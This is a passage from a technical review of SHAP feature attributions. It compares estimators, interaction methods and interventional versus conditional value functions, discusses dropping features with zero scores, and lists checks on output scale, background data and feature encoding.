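The refinements in the SHAP package account for most of the improvement, and Leverage SHAP roughly halves the remaining error on average. Even an error of 0.016 can exceed the SHAP values of minor features. Its square root is 0.13, so if the error is spread evenly over the 101 features of the crime data, each feature's share is about 1.3% of the length of the vector of SHAP values. Any SHAP value smaller than that would be mostly noise. The package's default budget is more than twice the one in this test, so its usual error should be lower.

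*Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks and also found Leverage SHAP more accurate than Kernel SHAP. In theory, both methods need only slightly more evaluations per feature as the number of features, $d$, grows. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that evaluations proportional to $d\log^4 d$ are enough for Kernel SHAP's error to follow its simple large-sample formula, compared with $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP. These are upper limits on the number of evaluations needed, so they do not prove that Kernel SHAP needs more than Leverage SHAP.

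In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) replace the linear regression with a polynomial that includes interaction terms, then convert the fitted polynomial into SHAP values. They prove that when the sets come in pairs, adding all two-way terms gives the same estimates as Kernel SHAP. The gains start with three-way terms, which cut the mean squared error about a thousandfold compared with Leverage SHAP on a property-price dataset with 15 features. But the regression needs more evaluated sets than terms, and 101 features have 166,650 three-way terms. In tables with 60 or more features, the researchers could include only a few three-way terms, and the improvement was modest.

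*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* presents OddSHAP, which leaves out terms with an even number of features because they don't affect the Shapley values. It fits a tree ensemble to estimate which of the remaining terms matter. A competing estimator, RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits trees to the value function and then corrects for their errors. The table gives mean squared errors with about 100 evaluations per feature.

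| Dataset | Features | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (language model) | 14 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 methods across eight datasets. Its advantage was smaller on the language model, where RegressionMSR did better. Tree-based methods may also benefit when the model they explain is made of trees, and *Verified SHAP* found one such method erratic on neural networks.

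All these comparisons measure errors in explanations of single rows, so the effect on a global ranking has to be inferred. On NHANES, OddSHAP's squared error is about a tenth of Leverage SHAP's. If the errors are random, using OddSHAP instead would reduce the score of a feature the model ignores to about a third.

### Interactions that exact values still hide

Better estimators bring Kernel SHAP closer to the exact SHAP values, but the exact values also lose information. In $x_1+2x_1x_2$, for example, the effect of $x_1$ cancels in the exact calculation when $x_2=-1$, so more samples cannot recover it.

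Writing the model as a sum of pieces, as in the first section, keeps the interactions separate. In this functional decomposition, each piece is what a set's value adds to the pieces of all its smaller subsets. For a pair, this gives

$$m_{\{1,2\}}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing).$$

The full decomposition loses nothing, but it has as many pieces as there are sets. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values are a compromise. They report separate terms for interactions of up to $n$ features and divide larger interactions among those terms. With $n=1$ they are ordinary SHAP values, and with $n=d$ they are the full decomposition. The number of terms grows quickly:

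| Features | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about $10^{30}$ |

With 100 features, there are 5,050 terms for single features and pairs, more than the 2,248 feature sets that Kernel SHAP evaluates by default. For tree models, software can compute SHAP interaction values exactly. For other models, the shapiq package estimates interactions of any order. Thousands of terms are hard to read, but an analyst can rank the pairs by the mean absolute size of their interactions and look only at the largest.

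SHAP interaction values cover only pairs of features, so they misrepresent larger interactions. In the example where features 1, 2 and 3 must all be 1, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3. The interaction table puts 1/4 in the cell for each pair and −1/6 on the diagonal for each main effect. Yet no single feature or pair has any effect without the rest of the three. Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this limit for a related method, Faith-SHAP, whose terms for interactions of up to $k$ features are fully reliable only if the model has no larger interactions.

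The number of interactions also depends on the scale of the output. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict the time until an event such as death. A standard Cox model is additive in the logarithm of the risk at each moment, but it has interactions when the output is the risk itself or the probability of surviving. Explaining the logarithm would avoid those interactions and the sampling error they cause in Kernel SHAP, but the explanation would be in units that patients and doctors may find harder to interpret.

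Even an exact interaction value doesn't show how two features work together. Oh compares a model that returns 1 if either of two features is 1 with a model that returns 1 only if both are. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction is −1/4 both for the row (1,1) in the first model and for the row (1,0) in the second, even though either feature could replace the other in the first case and the missing feature switches the other off in the second. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished these two situations, while comparing a feature's standalone and in-context effects with the effect of the remaining features identified them about three quarters of the time.

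## Correlated features and near-zero scores

When features are correlated, even exact interventional SHAP values depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs that rarely occur. This affects how correlated features rank, and it means that a model may still depend on a feature whose score is zero.

### Inputs that do not occur in the data

Interventional SHAP fills in unknown features from background rows, so most of the inputs it gives the model combine values from two rows. These combinations are as realistic as any other row if the features are independent, but often unrealistic if the features are correlated. Suppose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Their values differ by more than 2 in only about eight real rows in a million, but in 16% of the combinations that take $x_1$ from one row and $x_2$ from another.

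Training does little to determine what a model returns for inputs unlike its training data. A linear model continues in a straight line, while a neural network may return almost anything. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" the clearest reason to avoid interventional SHAP in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The model's outputs for these inputs affect the SHAP values but not the predictions for real rows, so a developer can manipulate them to conceal the model's reliance on a feature.

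### Two features with a correlation of 0.9

With the two features above, the model $f=x_1-x_2$ is additive, so its interventional SHAP values are its terms, $x_1$ and $-x_2$. Each has a mean absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. But the two features are nearly equal in most rows, so the prediction has a mean absolute value of only 0.36. In a row with $x_1=1.5$ and $x_2=1.3$, for example, the attributions are 1.5 and −1.3, and the prediction is 0.2.

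Cancellation between correlated features can distort a ranking. In the model $f=x_1-x_2+0.5\,x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two features, $x_3$ scores 0.40 and ranks last, although it changes the prediction more on average than $x_1$ and $x_2$ do together.

Conditional SHAP takes the correlation into account. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected value of $x_2$ is $0.9x_1$, so the expected value of $x_1-x_2$ is just $0.1x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives

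$$\phi_1=0.55\,x_1-0.45\,x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.45\,x_1-0.55\,x_2 ,$$

and each feature scores 0.19. With these scores, $x_3$ would rank first.

The second model is simply $f=x_1$. Interventional SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0.80 and $x_2$ a score of 0. With conditional SHAP, knowing $x_2$ changes the expected prediction from 0 to $0.9x_2$ if $x_1$ is still unknown, and changes nothing if $x_1$ is known. The values are therefore

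$$\phi_1=x_1-0.45\,x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.45\,x_2 ,$$

with scores of about 0.50 and 0.36. The second feature gets more than 40% of the total, although the model never uses it.

| Model | Average size of prediction | Interventional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.36 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| $x_1$ | 0.80 | 0.80, 0 | 0.50, 0.36 |

In both models the disagreement disappears if the analyst treats the correlated pair as one group and adds the two signed SHAP values in each row before taking the absolute value. The group then scores 0.36 in the first model and 0.80 in the second, whichever value function the analyst uses. This works whenever the groups are independent of one another and the model has no interactions between groups. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) propose a similar grouping in *Explaining individual predictions when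 features are dependent*. However, the two sides disagree about which feature in the pair the model uses, and a group score doesn't show that.

### The case for attributions true to the model

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends interventional SHAP with a simpler version of the second example. Two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model returns $x_1$. When both are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, while interventional SHAP gives the whole 1/2 to $x_1$.

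Conditional SHAP satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom here, because learning $x_2$ changes the conditional value function. But Janzing and colleagues say people care whether the model depends on a feature, and this model doesn't depend on $x_2$.

They support this view with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs as they were. Causal inference calls this an intervention, and the average output under it is the interventional value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity despite an error in their theory, because the independence assumption they adopted as a shortcut leads to the correct definition.

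Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found larger errors for conditional SHAP. These experiments can't settle the dispute, because they measure error against the interventional SHAP value, $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, as the true attribution. A method designed to compute a different quantity will therefore show errors even if it computes that quantity correctly.

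In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional SHAP gave all seven nonzero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this could mislead a fairness audit, because conditional SHAP may suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not.

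Their other objection is about estimation. The simplest way to compute a conditional average is to use the training rows that match the known features exactly. If each of a row's values is unique in the data, knowing any one of them leaves only that row. The first feature added then gets the whole gap between the prediction and the average, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same SHAP value, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would therefore make every feature look equally important. Averaging over rows with similar values avoids this, but the results then depend on how similar the rows must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't count against conditional SHAP when the conditional distribution is known, as in the examples above.

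### The case for attributions true to the data

Aas and colleagues think the value function should be the best guess of the prediction from the known features alone, which is the conditional average if "best" means the lowest expected squared error. They regard Kernel SHAP's assumption of independence as an error that can make explanations very wrong even for a linear model, so they extend the method to estimate conditional distributions. The extension is more accurate in their tests, but they measure accuracy against exact conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues use the opposite standard in their experiments.

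Frye and colleagues argue that a model's formula is itself a poor guide. If two features are always equal, the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1-9x_2$ give the same prediction for every real row. Yet their interventional scores differ greatly:

| Formula | Interventional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.80, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.40 |
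| $10x_1-9x_2$ | 7.98, 7.18 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Someone who cares only about predictions for rows like those in the data has no reason to distinguish the three formulas. But their predictions would differ greatly if the features stopped following their usual relationship, for example because a sensor failed or an applicant misreported one of them. The third formula's interventional scores reveal this difference, but the conditional scores do not.

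Frye and colleagues' best experiment uses a task where the right answer is known. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features follow the opposite value, which makes the row an outlier. An isolation forest model separated the outliers from the other rows perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features got the five largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was very low, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

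The cause was splicing rows. Mixing a normal row in which most features are near 0 with one in which most are near 1 produces a row that looks like an outlier, and the model treats it as one. The comparison with the "average" is then partly a comparison with outliers that the method created. This is stronger evidence than the tests on linear models, because the researchers defined the correct answer by how they generated the data and not by either value function. The test still favours conditional SHAP in one respect, because an outlier here is by definition a row that breaks a correlation.

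Frye and colleagues also connect conditional SHAP values to how much each feature improves prediction. If a model always returns the true probability of an outcome, its conditional value function for a set of features is the best possible prediction from those features alone. To test the connection, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no facts about other drugs, then trained 1,024 more forests, one for every subset of the ten facts. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional SHAP value in the original forest. This comparison used signed averages for the true class, not mean absolute values. With only ten yes-or-no features, the researchers could also take conditional averages directly from the data.

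A feature's SHAP value can rise with the feature under one value function and fall under the other. In another of their examples, severely ill patients receive more treatment and die more often, though among equally ill patients treatment slightly lowers the death rate. A linear version is $f=x_1-0.2\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is severity, $x_2$ is treatment and the correlation is again 0.9. The interventional SHAP value of treatment is $-0.2x_2$, which falls as treatment increases. The conditional SHAP value is $0.25x_2+0.09x_1$, which rises with treatment because heavy treatment is a sign of severe illness. A doctor would need the interventional value to see how the model's output responds to the treatment column, and the conditional value to see what heavy treatment indicates about a patient.

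Frye and colleagues found that the results of SHAP's tree mode that uses stored training counts roughly followed the interventional values, with extra credit for the most predictive feature. They attribute this to the mode favouring features near the top of the trees. The mode is therefore not a quick way to compute conditional values.

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) argue that neither value function is right in general. They recommend interventional SHAP for explaining a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the process that generated the data, and they give an experiment for each.

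In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

That result was guaranteed because, for a linear model, the interventional SHAP value is exactly how far the output falls when the feature moves to its average, so no other order can do better at any step. The experiment therefore illustrates what interventional SHAP means but doesn't test it. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, which may be false for features such as income and debt.

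In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, once using interventional SHAP and once using conditional SHAP. Both rankings beat chance, but the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes by each position in the list. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Interventional SHAP then gives the true gene a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero score because it is correlated with the gene that Lasso kept.

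When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads coefficients over correlated features, they also found more of the true genes with interventional SHAP. They judged this about as effective as using conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A scientist may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

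Conditional scores also depend on which columns the table includes, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on four features, without body-mass index. When they included body-mass index in the explanation, it received credit and the other features looked less important. Including an unused feature can reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for something its developers left out on purpose, such as a protected characteristic. Chen and colleagues add that simple correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins. But this dependence also makes the ranking unstable. In the model $f=x_1$, adding one exact copy of $x_1$ to the table lowers the score of $x_1$ from 0.80 to 0.40, and adding three lowers it to 0.20, although the model and its predictions stay the same.

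Neither value function measures how the prediction would change if someone changed a feature in the real world and other features responded. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes one that does, but it requires knowledge of the causal relations among the features. For $f=x_1$, it would give $x_2$ its conditional score of 0.36 if $x_2$'s effect on $x_1$ fully accounts for their correlation, and zero if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or a third factor causes both.

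### Whether a feature with a score of zero can be dropped

Analysts also use the bottom of the ranking to decide which features a model doesn't need. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine whether this is safe for interventional SHAP. They say a feature can be discarded if rows that agree on all the other features always get the same prediction. A small score doesn't guarantee this, even if it is exactly zero.

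In one counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in the plane of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero at every point of the ring, yet the model's output on the ring clearly depends on $x_1$. A computer search found this function on a grid of cells. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, the search could require the SHAP value of $x_1$ to be zero in every cell of the ring while making the outputs of two cells with the same $x_2$ differ as much as possible. The outputs off the ring were free to vary, so the search could use them to cancel the effect of $x_1$ on its SHAP value.

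A smaller example of the same kind can be worked by hand. Let the model be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-4\,x_1x_2 ,$$

and suppose that only three kinds of row exist:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of rows | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has a zero in one of the two features, so the interaction never contributes and the prediction always equals $x_1$. For the first row, when only $x_1=1$ is known, SHAP averages the model's output over background values of $x_2$. Half of these values are 1, and for them the model returns −3, an output it never gives for a real row. The average is $(1-3)/2=-1$. Adding $x_1$ first therefore lowers the expected prediction from 0 to −1, while adding it second raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

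The ranking gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5. An analyst who dropped $x_1$ would be left with $x_2$, which has the same value in the first two rows. The model $f=x_1$ makes the same prediction as the original model on every row, but its scores are swapped. Conditional SHAP uses only feature combinations that occur in the data, and it gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0 for both models.

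These examples prove that a score of zero doesn't guarantee a feature is unimportant, but they don't show how often trained models behave this way, because people deliberately chose the models' outputs for inputs outside the data.

### The extended support and column shuffling

The ring example fails at points outside the ring, where the first feature's SHAP values are not zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore consider every combination of values that the features take individually, which they call the extended support. For the three rows above, it contains all six combinations of $x_1=-1,0,1$ with $x_2=0,1$. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere in the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in it. The extended support includes the real rows, so such a feature is safe to discard for them too.

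The proof splits the SHAP value into two averages:

$$\phi_i=A_i f-B_i f .$$

$A_i f$ averages the value function over sets that include feature $i$, and $B_i f$ averages it over sets that leave the feature out, so $B_i f$ can't depend on $x_i$. If $\phi_i$ is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and can't depend on $x_i$ either. The averaging in $A_i$ never completely removes a dependence on $x_i$, because one of the sets contains every feature, and for that set the value function is the model's own output, with a weight of $1/d$. Therefore $f$ doesn't depend on $x_i$.

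Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a version for small ones. An analyst first shuffles every column of the table separately. This keeps each feature's own distribution but removes the correlations, so the rows of the new table are spread over the extended support. The analyst then runs SHAP on the trained model with the shuffled rows, both as the rows to explain and as the background, and averages the absolute values as usual. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's score is at most $\varepsilon$, there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

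$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon ,$$

where $X^*$ is a random row with independent features.

In the three-row example, shuffling raises the score of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5, so the analyst would no longer drop it. But the score of $x_2$ stays at 0.5, even though $x_2$ isn't needed to predict real rows. So a high score after shuffling is not evidence that a feature is needed to predict real rows, though a low score is evidence that the feature is dispensable.

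The remedy also works with Kernel SHAP. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon+\eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how far the computed scores are from those that Kernel SHAP converges to as the number of samples grows. The proof doesn't assume that Kernel SHAP is close to the exact SHAP values, which is unusual for a result about the method.

### How much the bound guarantees

With ten features and a score of 0.01, the bound $d^2\varepsilon$ equals 1. This bound is uninformative for a model with outputs between 0 and 1, because any two such outputs differ by at most 1. A constant guess of 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only when it is below 0.25.

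| Number of features | Score at which the bound falls to 0.25 | Score needed for a typical error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |

Sampling noise alone would usually exceed the scores in the last line. If the SHAP estimates for an unused feature had random errors with a standard deviation of only 0.0001, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.00008, and with 100 features the bound would be 0.8.

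Analysts can get a tighter bound by using the mean squared SHAP value instead of the mean absolute value. The proof first bounds the squared error by $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value, then replaces the squares with absolute values, which are larger for numbers below 1. If a feature's SHAP value is 0.01 or −0.01 in every row, the mean square is 0.0001. With ten features, the squared error is then at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1.

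The factor $d^2$ is also too pessimistic for many models. In the shuffled table the features are independent, so SHAP divides each interaction evenly among its features, and the pieces of the model are uncorrelated. Let $g$ be the model without any of the pieces that contain feature $i$. If no interaction involves more than $k$ features, each missing piece is at most $k$ times as large as the share of it that feature $i$ received, and therefore

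$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g)^2\bigr]\le k^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i^2\bigr].$$

An ensemble of trees with at most three levels of splits has $k=3$, however many features there are. With a mean square of 0.0001, the bound is 0.0009, so the typical error is at most 0.03.

All these bounds measure error on shuffled rows. With a correlation of 0.9, a row in which both features equal 2 is about 15 times as common in the real table as in the shuffled one, so the bounds give errors on such rows far too little weight. With many correlated features, real rows can be a tiny part of the extended support, and the average error over all of it can be small even when the error on real rows is large.

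Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features, and they say better methods exist. They also found that most scientists who use the ranking in published work concentrate on the top features. Those who mention selecting features are usually careful and use the ranking only to decide what to study further.

### Ranking features and selecting them

In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) question whether Shapley values should be used to select features. They use small counterexamples to argue that Shapley's axioms can work against the goals of feature selection, and examine the problem in simulations that include SHAP and SAGE. Whether an axiom is desirable depends on how the values will be used.

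Copies of a feature show how this can happen. Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, that $x_3$ is independent of both, and that the model is

$$f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+0.4\,x_3 .$$

The scores are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.32 with either value function. An analyst who keeps the top two features keeps both copies and drops $x_3$, although $x_1$ and $x_3$ together contain all the information. The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for the copies, which is a fair division of credit, but someone selecting features needs only one of them. If four copies shared the same total weight, each would score 0.20, and a cutoff of 0.25 would remove the most important variable in the table entirely.

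*Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains the mismatch. A selection method returns a set of features rather than dividing credit among them, so the Shapley axioms don't apply to it directly. For selection, symmetry means that the analyst can swap one feature for an equivalent one without making the set worse, but the set doesn't have to include both. Selection also has no counterpart to the additivity axiom or to the rule that the values must sum to the total.

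The problem also affects other importance scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, find that correlation distorts both Shapley values that divide up a model's predictive power and LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions become when an analyst leaves out one feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that Shapley values can also make the opposite error, giving importance to irrelevant features, and concludes that this undermines their use for feature selection and scientific discovery.

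Yet selecting features by SHAP can work well enough in practice. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained a tree ensemble on 87 features from LendingClub, ranked them with SHAP and used the top features to train simpler models. Performance barely improved beyond ten features. One measure of performance was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. A largely additive model reached an AUROC of 0.674 with all the features and 0.672 with the top 20.

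Schwartz and colleagues trained new models on the selected features and tested them on later loans, so their conclusion doesn't depend on what the SHAP scores mean. But the task was undemanding, since logistic regression with all the features already reached an AUROC of 0.665, and they didn't compare SHAP with a dedicated selection method. They also warn that SHAP can give correlated features opposite signs or split credit between them, and recommend checking correlations before finalising the feature list. When they removed lower-ranked features that correlated highly with others, AUROC rose by less than 0.002.

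### What would settle the choice of value function

Sarpong and Commey write that when two attribution methods disagree, the question of which is correct is "usually ill-posed". Once someone specifies the purpose of the attributions, they can often measure which value function serves it better.

A bank that wants to know how its model responds to its inputs can test the rankings by changing inputs in real rows, running the model and checking which ranking better predicts how much the output changes. The changed rows should contain only combinations of values that could occur, because an advantage that interventional SHAP shows only on impossible applicants is irrelevant to the bank. The test should also use models with interactions, because for linear models the answer follows from the definition of SHAP values.

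A scientist looking for features that carry information about an outcome can test rankings by simulating outcomes from real feature tables and counting how many true causes each ranking finds. Chen and colleagues did this with gene data, but only for linear models and one way of generating the response. Repeating the experiment with tree ensembles, neural networks and several kinds of simulated outcome would show whether conditional SHAP still finds more true causes. The experiment would also need to include models that already spread credit among correlated features, such as Elastic Net, since these may make the conditional calculation unnecessary.

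Such experiments need to separate the effect of the value function from errors in estimating it. Conditional SHAP could perform worse because its value function is wrong for the purpose or because the conditional distributions are poorly estimated. Simulating features from a known distribution makes it possible to compute exact conditional values, and comparing these with the estimated ones would show how much of the worse performance comes from estimation. On real tabular data, large differences between two reasonable estimators would be a reason not to rely on either.

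The direct way to test whether features can be dropped is to retrain the model without them and compare the two models' accuracy on new data. The test should remove correlated features together as well as one at a time, because each may seem unnecessary only while the others remain in the model.

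## What to check before using SHAP values as an explanation

An analyst can test for most of the problems in the previous sections before relying on a ranking or a plot. The checks that can make later ones unnecessary come first. Failing a check rules out the conclusion that depended on it, but doesn't make the SHAP values useless.

### Is the conclusion about the model, the data or a cause?

The analyst writes the intended conclusion as a sentence and checks whether it describes the model, the data or a cause. "The model gives higher churn scores to customers who have complained by phone" is about the model. "Customers who have complained by phone leave more often" is about the data, and "complaint calls make customers leave" is about a cause. SHAP values are direct evidence only for the sentence about the model. If the company disconnected its complaints line, the model's scores would fall,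 but the company probably wouldn't keep more customers.

Researchers often treat explanations of a model as if they were evidence about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mainly from business research, that used SHAP or the similar method LIME, and found this error in 42.5% of them. One paper, for example, used SHAP values to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer. In leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

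Wang and colleagues then tested how often such conclusions are right. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each from known functions, varying the number of features, their correlation, and the number of non-linear terms and interactions. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model and kept the best one. To test direction, they changed one feature's value in a single row and checked whether its SHAP value and the true outcome moved in the same direction. To test importance, they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true function, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

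SHAP did well on both tests on average, but in the worst datasets the rank correlation fell to about 0.5. It did better with more accurate models, and an extra five percentage points of accuracy was associated with a direction score about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But some accurate models gave misleading results, especially when features were strongly correlated.

The importance test favours SHAP because the "true" ranking is itself a SHAP ranking. It measures how far the trained model departs from the true function, but doesn't test whether the mean absolute SHAP value is a good measure of importance. The simulations were also favourable to causal conclusions, because each table contained every feature that affected the outcome. Real tables usually lack some causes, so a model may rely on features that are only correlated with the missing ones. Wang and colleagues recommend using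 SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

If SHAP values are the only evidence for a causal conclusion, the analyst should not draw it. Supporting it would take an experiment or a study designed to deal with hidden common causes, which can require far more work than all the other checks together.

### The output scale

A classifier's output can be a log-odds score, a probability or a yes-or-no decision, and each has its own SHAP values. The analyst should compute them for the output that the conclusion is about, then repeat the calculation for another output to see whether the ranking changes.

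Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied this with a logistic regression on two independent, normally distributed features. The model is additive in log-odds, but converting log-odds into probabilities creates an interaction, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. The table shows the ratio of the first feature's global score to the second's, in simulations of a million rows with average log-odds of zero.

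| Standard deviations of the two terms, in log-odds | Log-odds | Probability | Yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |

When spreads are very small, the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is almost straight, so the two scales agree. Explanations of single rows can differ between scales more than the global scores suggest. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and average log-odds of 1, a SHAP value had different signs on the two scales in 10.7% of rows, and the most important feature differed in 5.5%.

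The first feature still ranked first in all these simulations, but changing the scale of the model's output can reverse a ranking. Suppose one feature raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 with equal chance, and an independent yes-or-no feature, present in 10% of rows, adds 6. In log-odds, the rare feature ranks first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.08 compared with 1 for the other feature. In probabilities, it ranks second, with 0.09 compared with 0.21, because a probability can't rise above 1 however much the log-odds increase.

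If the order changes with the scale, the analyst shouldn't call one feature more important without naming the scale. Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing the scale to suit the model's use, with probabilities for a bank that estimates default rates and decisions for one that accepts or rejects applications. SHAP values for decisions need extra care near the threshold, because a tiny difference between two applicants there can change the values abruptly. Checking whether the order changes takes one more SHAP run.

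### The background data

SHAP values also depend on the rows used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey consider this a fault only if researchers fail to state their choice of rows, or if they present the result as the only correct one. An analyst can check the choice in two ways.

One check is to repeat the calculation with another random sample of background rows of the same size. In a linear model, SHAP values depend on the feature's distance from its background average, and with 100 background rows that average is typically off by a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. For a normally distributed feature, an error of this size gives the SHAP value the wrong sign in about 4% of rows, compared with about 1% when there are 1,000 background rows. If a sign or rank changes between samples, the analyst should use more background rows before drawing a conclusion from it.

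Another check is to recompute the mean absolute SHAP values with a different background group. Suppose a lender's model is $x_1+x_2$, and among its applicants $x_1$ is −1 or +1 and $x_2$ is −0.5 or +0.5, with equal chance. With the applicants as the background, the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0.5. With a background of past borrowers who average 0 on $x_1$ and 1.5 on $x_2$, the scores are 1 and 1.5. Both rankings are correct, because the applicants differ from one another mainly in $x_1$ but from the past borrowers mainly in $x_2$. When the ranking depends on the background group, the conclusion has to state which one was used.

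Each of these comparisons takes another SHAP run.

### Feature encoding

Even a change in how the table records a feature can alter the explanation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on two census tables from Virginia. The table used to predict incomes above $50,000 had 46,144 people, and the one used to predict public health insurance coverage had 25,524. They changed how the tables represented age and race and compared the explanations.

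In one person's explanation, age ranked first, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.99. The researchers then divided ages into 12 equal-width ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. With the same model, the absolute SHAP value fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places, and its rank sometimes changed by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Asian people into one category, or White and Black people, could bring the importance of race close to zero.

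Hwang and colleagues explain the effect with a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30. If few applicants are that young, knowing her exact age can change the expected prediction a lot. Knowing only that she is under 50 changes it less, because most applicants are under 50.

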